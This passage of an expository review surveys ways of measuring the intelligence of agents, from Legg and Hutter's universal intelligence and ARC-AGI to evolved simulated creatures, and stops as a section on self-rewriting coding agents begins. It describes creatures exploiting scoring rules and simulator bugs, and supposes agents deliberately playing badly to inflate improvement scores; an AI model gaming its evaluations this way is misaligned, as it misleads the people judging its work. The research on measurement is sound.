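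Limiting prior exposure is less effective by itself. A table that covers only old questions has no answers to new ones, but a complete table already includes them. A judge of evolving programs would do best to combine the two limits, by capping the size of each program and generating some challenges only after the program is finished. Block could answer that a judge that caps size no longer relies on behaviour alone, since it uses a fact about the agent's internals. That seems right, but a program's size is much easier to check than whether it reasons.

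*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had anticipated one such objection, that the machine couldn't discuss recent events. He answered that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years can still be intelligent. He also said that the programmers could prepare a machine for a test of any fixed length. The machine's behaviour could still expose it if the judge kept talking for longer than the programmers had planned.

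### A score over every computable environment

The best-known attempt to define intelligence as performance accepts Block's machine without embarrassment. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, argue that if an agent can solve a huge range of problems, it doesn't matter whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They compared dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

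Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is a sum over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and that has a limit on total reward.

An *environment* is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The rewards define the agent's goal. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. Over ten rounds with a reward of 0.1 for each correct guess, an agent that always guesses "one" has an expected total reward, V, of 0.5, and an agent that always guesses "none" has a V of 0.25. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess, so V is also higher for agents that learn quickly. Legg and Hutter limit the total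 reward in any environment to 1, which keeps the sum over environments finite.

K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

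Some environments must count more than others, because infinitely many environments can't have equal shares of a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers, but it gives 58 next. 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, and an agent that expects simple patterns will do well under weights that favour simple environments.

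*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations may be a good habit for an agent, but it is a separate claim that success in simple worlds should count for more.

Weighting all possible problems equally would be no better. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) explains that, by the "no free lunch" theorems, no method beats any other on average under certain even distributions over every possible problem, because any pattern is as likely to break as to continue. Hernández-Orallo considers such distributions unrealistic, since physical laws and living things produce regularities. But the theorems still imply that a judge who averages over problems can rank agents only by assuming that some problems matter more.

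Legg and Hutter check their formula on a series of simple agents. The lowest-scoring agent acts at random. A better one keeps a table of which action earned the most after each observation. It can't handle an environment that rewards switching between "up" and "down" because it doesn't remember its last action. A third agent with a longer memory can handle that environment.

Both of these agents do poorly in an environment that works like a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately, whereas climbing gives nothing until the agent slides down on the next turn. Suppose sliding is worth 1 now, resting is worth a sixteenth as much, and the value of each reward halves with every turn of delay. Resting for two turns then earns 0.09, while climbing and sliding earns 0.5. Only an agent that plans two steps ahead will climb deliberately. The formula generally ranks these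 agents as one would expect, and it places the chess computer Deep Blue below the agent with the simple table because Deep Blue can only play chess.

### A toy case with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments. The first pays for pressing the left button, the second pays for alternating between two buttons, and the third is chess. A general learner picks up the two button games quickly but is bad at chess. A chess program plays perfectly and does badly at everything else. The program lengths here are unrealistically short, to keep the arithmetic simple:

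| Environment | Weight in language 1 | Weight in language 2 | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 2⁻² = 1/4 | 2⁻⁴ = 1/16 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alternating | 2⁻³ = 1/8 | 2⁻⁵ = 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 2⁻⁵ = 1/32 | 2⁻¹ = 1/2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

In language 1, the learner's score is 0.225 + 0.100 + 0.003 = 0.328. The chess program gets 0.050 + 0.025 + 0.031 = 0.106, so the learner is about three times as intelligent by this measure.

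Language 2 has chess built in, so a one-bit program is enough to describe chess. The agents and rewards are unchanged, but the learner now scores 0.131 and the chess program 0.519.

### Why the score depends on the language

The *reference machine* is the idealised computer, in effect the programming language, used to define K. For many purposes the choice makes little difference. Any general-purpose language can run a translator for any other, so changing the language changes K by at most the translator's length. If K is a million bits, a thousand-bit translator hardly matters.

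But the formula uses 2^(−K), so a 10-bit change in K multiplies or divides a weight by about 1,000. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, adds that the shortest programs receive most of the weight, and a change of language affects their lengths most in proportion. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple machines.

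Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no such guarantee in general. In one of their constructions, an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever again. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. The other environments share the remaining 0.1%, and each still has some weight, as the theory requires. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001.

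The same method works against AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which has the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter make AIXI's first action the one that leads to hell. They also show that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some reference machine. They conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

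These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. One researcher tried to identify the simplest machines by comparing how easily different machines can imitate one another, but the mathematics gave no stable answer. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen.

Dropping the weights and ranking agents by dominance alone doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other if the judge includes all computable environments. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. De Jong and Pollack's theorem avoids this by assuming that no challenge favours an agent with no superior ability. In a suite of all computable environments, that assumption fails whenever two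 agents would act differently.

A lookup table can also nearly match AIXI under Leike and Hutter's version of the score, in which later rewards count for less. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, the first 90 steps carry 99% of the total weight, so an agent that has memorised what AIXI would do for those steps scores within 0.01 of it. If each step has only two possible observations, the table needs about 2⁹⁰, or 10²⁷, entries, which is again finite but impossible to store.

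### Why nobody can compute the score

Even with an agreed language, nobody can calculate K exactly. Finding a 200-bit program for an environment proves that K is at most 200. Proving that K is exactly 200 requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running after a year, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually finish and produce the right result. The full score would also require testing the agent in infinitely many environments.

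Legg and Hutter regard the formula as a definition rather than a test, and compare it to the definition of a random sequence. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every pattern. If they had defined it as one that passes a particular list of tests, somebody could have written a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that people should likewise look for better approximations to universal intelligence without redefining it to suit the tests.

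This is a reasonable defence of a definition that nobody can compute. It doesn't address the dependence on a reference machine, because every approximation has to use one.

### Turning the definition into a test

The earliest practical test in this tradition, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado's C-test (1998), came before the formula. It asks people to continue series of letters, ranked by a complexity measure that counts both a program's length and its running time. One of the easier items is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the answer is g because the letters alternate between a series that moves back one letter at a time and one that moves forward two. People did worse on more complex series, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. But Legg and Hutter consider it essential that an agent can act and see what happens, which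 the C-test doesn't allow.

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive successor, the anytime test, in 2010. *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes* (Insa Cabrera, 2010), a student project that built software for it, explains the test's two aims. The test should be universal, so that people, animals and machines can take it, and it should work at any speed and for any length of time. An examiner can stop it early for a rough estimate or let it run for a more reliable one. The test adapts its challenges to the agent, as computerised school tests do.

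The design also excludes environments in which the agent's actions don't affect its rewards, since these can't be used to tell agents apart. It balances the remaining environments so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. Otherwise, an agent could score well just because its environments gave high rewards.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduced a test closer to the original formula, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). It generates environments by writing random programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. Short programs turn up more often than long ones because each extra symbol makes a particular program less likely. The sampling therefore gives shorter programs more weight without anyone having to calculate K. The agent's AIQ is its average reward.

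The test gives each program 1,000 computing steps per turn and discards those that take longer. It also discards programs that never read the agent's actions or never write a reward. It runs every remaining program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that random actions earn zero on average.

Legg and Veness ran five learning programs and a random agent for 100,000 turns in each environment, and the ranking matched their expectations. The random agent scored zero. Scores rose from a program that tracks only the average reward for each action, through three increasingly elaborate versions of a standard learning method, to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, so a judge that stopped early would have selected a different agent for breeding.

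The order stayed much the same when the environments' available memory or the reward format changed. This is mild evidence against Leike and Hutter's worst case, but all these variations used BF. The test's validity also depends on its designers' expectations about which programs are smarter, and they admit that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct.

AIQ uses a technique that would suit Lamb's parent rule very well. To compare two versions of an agent, Legg and Veness give both the same random environments, so that neither gets an easier sample. The variance of the difference is then

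Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

In the earlier example, each score has a standard deviation of 5. If using the same environments for both scores makes them correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation of their difference falls from about 7 to √(25 + 25 − 40), or about 3.

### Easy worlds and limited time

A problem with weighting by simplicity is that easy environments tend to count most. In Legg and Veness's sample, almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. They found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many with about thirty seemed incomprehensible.

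Hernández-Orallo argues that the difficulty of a challenge should depend on its simplest acceptable solution, whereas the formula measures the complexity of the environment. An extremely complicated environment can still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. For a letter series this makes no difference, because the program that generates the series also solves it. In an interactive world, the rules and the solution can differ greatly in complexity. He would first decide how much each level of difficulty should count, and then choose challenges at each level. If every level counts equally, an agent that succeeds up to level 20 scores twice as much as one that succeeds up to level 10.

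*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) addresses another omission in universal intelligence, the time an agent takes to act. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second and the other a million years. Dividing the reward by the time used would be a simple correction, but it favours what the paper calls "hyperactive" agents. A program that makes 1,000 random moves a second and earns 0.01 points per move gets 10 points a second, while a careful program that earns a full point every second gets only 1.

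Schaul and colleagues instead propose a fixed amount of time for each game, divided into a learning phase and a scored phase. The agent decides when to switch and can't go back. Because the learning phase isn't scored, an agent gains nothing by hiding its skill early on. A judge that measured improvement from early games to late ones would reward an agent for playing badly at first, much as Ofria's test rewarded organisms that stopped reproducing while being tested.

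### People against a simple learning program

The hardest check on these ideas was to give one of the tests to people. For his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) compared people with Q-learning, a simple program that stores an estimate of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates it after every reward. He wanted to know whether the difference in scores would match the real difference in intelligence.

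Legg and Veness describe a test in which other researchers compared people with the Q-learning algorithm. Each environment was a small world of three, six or nine places with random connections between them. Rewards and punishments moved through these places along a fixed random path, and the agent had to work out where to go. The researchers estimated each world's complexity by compressing its description with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. People did no better than Q-learning in these environments.

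The test probably lacks validity, at least for comparing agents as different as people and Q-learning. Taking Boring's sentence literally would mean accepting that they are equally intelligent, even though Q-learning can't hold a conversation, plan a meal or read the instructions for the experiment.

Legg and Veness suspect that the worlds had too little structure. If a pattern is random, the best an agent can do is keep accurate records, which a program does perfectly and a person does badly. Human strengths such as analogy, language and knowledge of physical objects were useless. Legg and Hutter had already suggested that people might not score very high on universal intelligence compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in information from the human senses.

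The result shows that even abstract challenges can favour one kind of agent, just as a test about human culture would. It doesn't refute the formula, since a few tiny worlds are a poor sample of all computable environments.

### Filling the test with other agents

Very short random programs also leave out the predators, rivals and partners that shaped animal intelligence. A random program of 20 symbols, for example, will almost never contain another capable agent. In 2011 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to add such agents, which they called the Darwin-Wallace distribution after the two naturalists who developed the theory of natural selection.

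The first round fills the test environments with randomly chosen agents, most of them very simple. Agents that do well become more likely to appear in the next round's environments, and the process repeats. Suppose that half of the first pool scores 0.6 and the other half 0.3, and that an agent's chance of entering the next pool is proportional to its score. The higher-scoring agents then make up two thirds of the second pool and, if the scores stay the same, four fifths of the third. In reality the scores would change, because the other agents in each environment would be stronger.

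Because agents are tested against one another, social skills such as predicting, cooperating and deceiving count toward the score without anyone having to write a challenge for them. A score makes sense only together with the round it came from, since 0.6 among beginners may indicate less intelligence than 0.4 among experts. The reference machine still influences which agents are in the first pool. The proposal is mainly theoretical, because a judge would have to test enormous numbers of agents against one another to follow it closely.

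### Measuring how efficiently an agent learns

All these scores measure how well an agent performs. Hernández-Orallo points out that such results can reflect the intelligence of an agent's designers more than its own, and suggests that the team behind Deep Blue, rather than the computer, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Block likewise attributed his machine's intelligence to its designers.

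The AI researcher François Chollet built a rival definition on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice, so skill alone is not evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which an agent acquires new skills. Leaving out most of the detail, his measure for one task works like this:

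efficiency = skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the agent knows about the task before it starts, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the final test differs greatly from the practice. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach 80% on a new game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10,000, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. A judge that used only the final score would rate the two equally. Block's machine scores extremely badly because it starts with every answer.

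Chollet's definition shares some practical problems with Legg and Hutter's, because its exact version measures knowledge in program lengths that nobody can compute, and somebody has to choose the tasks. Chollet argues that the tasks should resemble those people face, since he thinks no test can be neutral towards every possible world. This deliberately gives up universality, which seems a sensible choice after the experiment with Q-learning.

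He applied the idea in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, often three. A hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape", turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the agent has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic knowledge that people acquire early in life, for example about objects, counting, simple geometry and goals. Each puzzle has its own rule, and some puzzles remain secret so that they can serve as held-out challenges.

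ARC controls prior knowledge and experience but doesn't measure them. It assumes that everyone has the same basic knowledge, but a developer can train a program on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Scores also depend on the amount of computing used. In December 2024, the organisers reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had solved 75.7% of a set of semi-private puzzles within their cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in the training data. To measure intelligence as Chollet defines it, these scores would have to account for what the model had already learned.

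ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but used puzzles that require combining several rules. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The agent has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. This is closer to Chollet's definition because it counts the experience an agent gathers during the test, though it still can't measure how much the agent practiced on similar games beforehand. It also tests exploration, which Legg and Hutter found lacking in the C-test.

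### Checking what a benchmark measures

Most AI benchmarks are not based on a formal definition of intelligence, and many do not clearly define even the narrower abilities they test. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Many of the benchmarks used vague or disputed definitions of the ability they were supposed to test. Only about 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects ability or chance in which questions were asked.

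A benchmark can also require abilities other than the one it is named for. A mathematical word problem requires reading as well as arithmetic, so a model that fails may have misread the question or made an arithmetic error. The total score can't distinguish these causes, just as Tryon's count of wrong turns couldn't distinguish a good sense of direction from indifference to noisy machinery.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, tries to separate them by describing each question before scoring any agent on it. The team wrote 18 scales for what a question may demand, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge. A language model uses written criteria to assign each question a level on every scale. A question might need level 1 arithmetic but level 4 knowledge of chemistry. The team then estimates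 a model's ability on a scale as the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

A question's level here doesn't depend on which agents take the test, so a stronger generation doesn't lower it. By contrast, the item information used to choose challenges relies on a difficulty that comes from the results of the agents that have tried the question. The levels also show what a benchmark contains. The team found that one set of civil service exam questions, which other researchers had used to test logical reasoning, also required specialised knowledge. Another benchmark, meant to test reasoning about time, had mostly questions of middling difficulty, so it gave little information about very weak or very strong models.

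The method replaces one overall score with a profile, which can be used to predict results on new questions from their demands. Its validity depends on the scales. If a question requires an ability that none of the 18 describes, the profile will wrongly attribute success or failure on it to one of the others. Using the method to judge evolved programs would probably require new scales, since many of the existing ones assume an agent that has learned from human writing.

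## Simulated bodies tested on new tasks or by survival alone

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to walk, swim and jump. Each creature was a set of connected blocks with a small network that controlled the forces at its joints, and the blocks and the network evolved together. Sims had trouble scoring speed, even though it should be easier to score than intelligence because a physics simulator tracks the exact position of every object.

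Lehman and colleagues describe what went wrong when Sims scored land creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like crawling, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. When a uniform pole 10 metres tall topples, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, so it averages half a metre per second over the ten seconds without any muscles. Sims solved this by letting each creature settle under gravity before he began to reward movement.

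The new rule still relied on the simulator's physics, which had faults. The simulator calculated motion in short steps, and its errors built up when something moved fast. Some swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and sped through the water on the energy these errors created. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, and a bug in the collision code threw them into the air. Sims had to repair the physics, because these creatures really were moving fast or high in their simulated world and changing the scoring rule wouldn't have helped much.

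Peter Krcah later bred jumping creatures in a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes also a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some very tall creatures now seemed to jump almost ten times as high as before. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

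A third rule would probably stop this. At each moment, the judge could measure the height of whichever part is lowest at that moment, and score the greatest value. The tower and pole below have invented sizes:

| What the judge scores | 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm | 100 cm tower that stands still | 100 cm pole that swings its foot up to 70 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of the centre of gravity | about 15 cm | 50 cm | about 80 cm |
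| Greatest height of the block that started lowest | 7 cm | 0 cm | 70 cm |
| Greatest height of the lowest part at each moment | 7 cm | 0 cm | about 0 cm |

Even the third rule would reward a creature that used a collision error like the one in Sims's simulator. Krcah discovered the falling poles by watching them, because judged by their scores alone, they looked like excellent jumpers.

### Bodies examined on eight new tasks

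A judge can also test evolved creatures on tasks that weren't used to select them. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues did this in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021), using bodies with a round head and up to ten limbs. Mutations add or remove limbs, or change their size, density and joints. Offspring inherit only the body, so each starts with a neural network whose settings are random, which learns to control the body by trial and error over 5 million steps. A body's selection score is the reward it earns near the end of this training.

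Each run began with 576 bodies. The program repeatedly picked four at random and made the highest scorer a parent. Once trained, the parent's mutated child replaced the oldest body in the population, regardless of the older body's score. One lucky training result therefore couldn't keep a lineage in the population forever, because the descendants had to do well too. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

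The team evolved bodies in three kinds of environment. In the first, they had to travel as far as possible over flat ground. In the second, they had to do the same over a new random series of hills, steps and rubble in every trial. In the third, they had to push a box to a target over similar rough ground.

Falling was a problem here too, so the team ended a trial whenever the head dropped below half its starting height. Without this rule, almost all the creatures immediately fell and moved like snakes. Even with it, some bodies on flat ground evolved to fall forwards and catch themselves on a limb attached to the head.

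After evolution, the team took the ten best bodies from each environment and tested them on eight tasks:

| Ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Agility | Run back and forth between two points; reach a random point; cross an arena full of obstacles; visit as many different squares as possible |
| Stability | Climb out of a bowl surrounded by small hills; move along a 10° slope |
| Manipulation | Push a box along a 10° slope; move a ball to a target |

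Each body learned each task five times, always with a new controller that started from random settings. Gupta and colleagues define *morphological intelligence* as how much a body helps a controller learn new tasks quickly and well.

Bodies that had evolved to push boxes did better than those that had evolved on flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from rough ground without a box beat the flat-ground bodies on five of the six agility and stability tasks, but did about as well as them on the manipulation tasks. When the team cut training to 1 million steps, both groups from the harder environments did better than the flat-ground bodies on all eight tasks.

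Bodies also became easier to control as they evolved. Within ten generations, the average training time needed to reach a fixed standard fell by half, although selection depended only on performance at the end of training. Biologists call a related process the Baldwin effect, in which later generations learn more easily what earlier ones learned slowly. The researchers suggest that evolution had favoured bodies that were more stable and used less energy. Bodies that used less energy relative to their weight and reward did learn faster, but this is a correlation. A direct test would change only a body's stability.

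### Why the later examination supports a stronger claim

The selection scores couldn't have shown which environment produced the most adaptable bodies, because they measured performance on different tasks. Average scores roughly tripled on flat and rough ground and doubled in the box task, but a body that runs well on flat ground can be compared with one that pushes a box over rubble only if both are tested on the same task.

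Selection scores also tend to overstate how good the winners are. Each body trained only once during evolution, so some of the top scorers had been lucky. Gupta and colleagues retrained the leading bodies with five new sets of random numbers before choosing the best. The eight tasks then required training again, so luck in earlier runs didn't carry over to the task scores.

The main advantage is that the eight tasks were held-out challenges. Krcah's falling poles would have scored high on every repeat of his test, but a different task, such as jumping over a fence, probably would have exposed them.

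The tasks were not equally new to all the bodies. Those from the box environment had evolved pincer-like arms that reached forward, and pushing a box along a slope is close to what they had evolved to do. The bowl and the slope may also suit bodies from rough ground. But familiar terrain can't explain why the bodies from rough ground without a box beat the flat-ground bodies on at least three of the four agility tasks, which take place in flat arenas.

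Each environment has 50 results per task, but they come from ten bodies and only three evolutionary runs. Since the claim is about how an environment affects evolution, the number of independent cases is closer to three than to 50. The measure's name also overstates what was measured. Tryon would probably have preferred something like "reward after 1 million training steps on eight movement tasks".

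### Other searches and other fall rules

Training a controller for every body takes a lot of computation. According to *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026), a later method, LOKI, reduces this by sharing controllers among groups of similar bodies. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025), which introduced LOKI, reports that the bodies LOKI evolved on flat ground did better than those from Gupta and colleagues' method on six of eight test tasks. They were also more varied, including crawlers and crab-like bodies that spun or rolled. A more varied search can therefore produce adaptable bodies without a harder environment. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) extends this kind of work from walking to handling many different objects.

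*Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* defines "morphological intelligence" differently, as performance after learning minus performance before it. The two definitions can rank bodies differently. A body that improves from 0 to 50 scores higher on this measure than one that improves from 40 to 80, even though it ends up performing worse. In the paper's control experiment, every offspring inherited its parent's controller but got a random body. The gain from learning still grew over the generations, but more slowly, so some of the growth in the main experiment probably came from better inherited controllers rather than better bodies. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every controller from scratch.

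The most serious challenge concerns the rule about falling. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, took 100 bodies that Gupta and colleagues' method had evolved and trained new controllers for all of them to walk on flat ground. They used three versions of the rule: a training trial ended when the body's central sphere fell below 20% of its starting height, or below 50%, or not at all because of a fall. They then scored every controller under the same conditions. The average reward per step, which is close to the speed in metres per second, was:

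| Where the bodies evolved | 20% rule | 50% rule | No fall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 2.43 | 1.84 | 1.45 |
| Rough ground | 2.30 | 1.47 | 2.00 |
| Rough ground with a box | 2.65 | 2.32 | 2.09 |

The flat-ground bodies beat those from rough ground under either fall rule, but clearly lost without one. The ranking of individual bodies changed even more. Rankings under the 50% rule and without a fall rule correlated at only 0.21, whereas chance differences between training runs alone would have left a correlation of about 0.89. This is partly because some bodies find the 50% rule nearly impossible to satisfy. Eleven typically broke it within 0.4 seconds even after training, but leaving them out raised the correlation only to 0.25.

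Gupta and colleagues used new tasks in their later examination but still ended trials after a fall, as they had during evolution. Qiu and colleagues tested only walking, so their results don't show whether the rankings on the eight tasks would change too. The box-pushing bodies had the highest average under all three versions, which is mildly reassuring. A judge can reduce the risk by ranking each body by its worst result under several rules. In these data, bodies chosen this way kept at least 91% of the reward of the best bodies for each rule, and more than 80% on average when the choice and the check used different training runs.

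### The case against preset goals

Some researchers think the judge should not decide who reproduces. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the biologist Thomas Ray argues that simulations with fixed genes and fixed fitness functions are "dead ended, not alive", because organisms can't find new ways to survive when the experimenter decides in advance what counts as success. He argues that organisms left to themselves will find ways of exploiting one another that no experimenter would think to reward.

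He tested this in Tierra, a virtual computer for self-copying programs. He started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Programs competed for processor time and space in a memory that held about 60,000 instructions. Unlike Avida, Tierra gave no extra processor time for solving logic problems.

Tierra also had an unusual way of jumping from one part of a program to another. Each jump instruction contained a short pattern instead of an address, and the system searched outward in memory for the nearest matching pattern, which might belong to another program. A program could therefore lose its own copying code and use a neighbour's. Such parasites evolved, followed by programs that were immune to them and then by parasites that got around the immunity. Other programs caused parasites to copy them. Later, some programs could reproduce only in cooperative groups, and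 cheats invaded the groups.

This is strong evidence for part of Ray's argument. A judge who wanted to reward efficient copying would be unlikely to think of asking for parasites. Survival also can't be faked the way Krcah's jumps were, because it has no intended meaning beyond leaving descendants. But selecting by survival alone gives a researcher no control over what evolves. Tierra favours a program that can add numbers only if adding helps it reproduce. Ray also designed the instructions and the search for patterns, which made parasites possible.

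Larry Yaeger, then at Apple, used a judge only to get evolution started. His *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat world in which creatures with small neural networks see, eat, mate and fight. Everything they do uses energy, and dead creatures become food. A random first population may die out before any useful behaviour evolves, as Lamb feared his newborn programs might. If the population falls too low, PolyWorld adds creatures, some of them offspring of the highest scorers so far. The score rewards eating, mating, moving, living out a full lifespan and having energy left at death.

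Once births alone keep the population going, Yaeger writes, "there is no fitness function except survival". Some populations sustain themselves from the beginning and never need the score, while others never become self-sustaining. The early score addresses a practical problem with using survival as the only test, since selection can't improve a population that has died out. But it may also influence which ways of life are present when the score is no longer used.

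### A beach with no score

*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a much larger experiment at Harvard's Kempner Institute. An illustration shows 10,000 agents in a world of 1024 by 1024 squares. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, explains that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation". The underlying paper, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), reports populations of more than 60,000 agents.

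The agents need water, energy and a material called biomass. An agent with enough resources can produce a child whose neural network is a slightly altered copy of its own. These networks have no memory and don't learn during an agent's life. No judge's score affects how many offspring an agent leaves.

In one world with a sea and a beach, agents sometimes wandered out of the water, couldn't find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. Because the total biomass is fixed, the sea gradually lost the material that agents needed to reproduce. In one run without a compass sense, the whole population had died by about step 185,000. In a similar run with a compass, some agents began walking inland and back at around step 150,000. Within another 50,000 steps, these "miners" had cleared the beach of biomass.

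To detect mining in other runs, the researchers checked whether the loose biomass on land had fallen at least 10% below its previous peak. By this measure, in each of the three largest worlds, mining evolved in all four runs with a compass, but it evolved less reliably in the smaller worlds. Without a compass, it appeared in only one of the 20 beach runs in this comparison. The researchers concluded that mining evolves more consistently in larger worlds.

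That conclusion depends partly on the 10% threshold. The paper gives the size of the first fall in each run, so the runs can be counted again with a threshold of 20%:

| World size, with compass | Average first fall where mining occurred | Runs with a fall of 10% or more | Runs whose first fall was 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 14% | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 20% | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
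| 256 × 256 | 45% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 58% | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 82% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

With the higher threshold, the largest world goes from one of the best to the worst. Its agents weren't necessarily poor miners, because a larger beach extends further inland, so trips of the same length clear a smaller share of it, and some runs may have had larger falls later. Comparing the length of the agents' trips, or the biomass each one brought back, would be fairer. The link between world size and survival is more reliable because measuring extinction requires no threshold. In a larger set of 192 runs, populations in 512 by 512 worlds died out at about 4% of the rate in 128 by 128 worlds.

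Bejjani and colleagues also let agents attack one another in an ocean world and compared agents that could see nearby squares with agents that couldn't. In the 512 by 512 world, populations with vision averaged about 16,300 agents, while those without it averaged about 7,300. The sighted agents moved less and ate more, which is good evidence that they had evolved to find food by sight.

The evidence for predation is weaker. In the same world, sighted agents attacked a third as often as blind ones and killed 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.38 for blind ones. But one attack kills everyone in a three-by-three area, so an agent that can't see can still kill several by attacking in a crowd. In some smaller worlds, blind agents averaged more than one kill per attack. When the researchers looked at the simulations, they found that such crowds sometimes explained blind agents' high kill rates.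 An attack also counts as predation only if the attacker eats what its victim leaves behind, and the figures don't show whether this happened.

None of these measures affected which agents reproduced, so selection did not favor tricks that inflate the scores, which is an advantage over Sims's and Krcah's rules. But "mining", "predation" and John's broader phrase "intelligent behaviors" are still names for measurements, and a poor measurement can mislead the reader.

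John suggests that such agents could become "virtual lab rats" for further experiments. One useful experiment would be to move some miners to a beach with the sea on the opposite side. Their networks have no memory, so they may just follow a fixed rule such as "walk west when short of water", which would lead them further inland on the new beach.

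## Coding agents that rewrite themselves under a fixed benchmark

The agents on the Harvard beach changed only through random mutation. A coding agent built on a language model can instead read its own source code and decide what to change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. The system is named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) makes the change and then tests the result.

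### One generation, step by step

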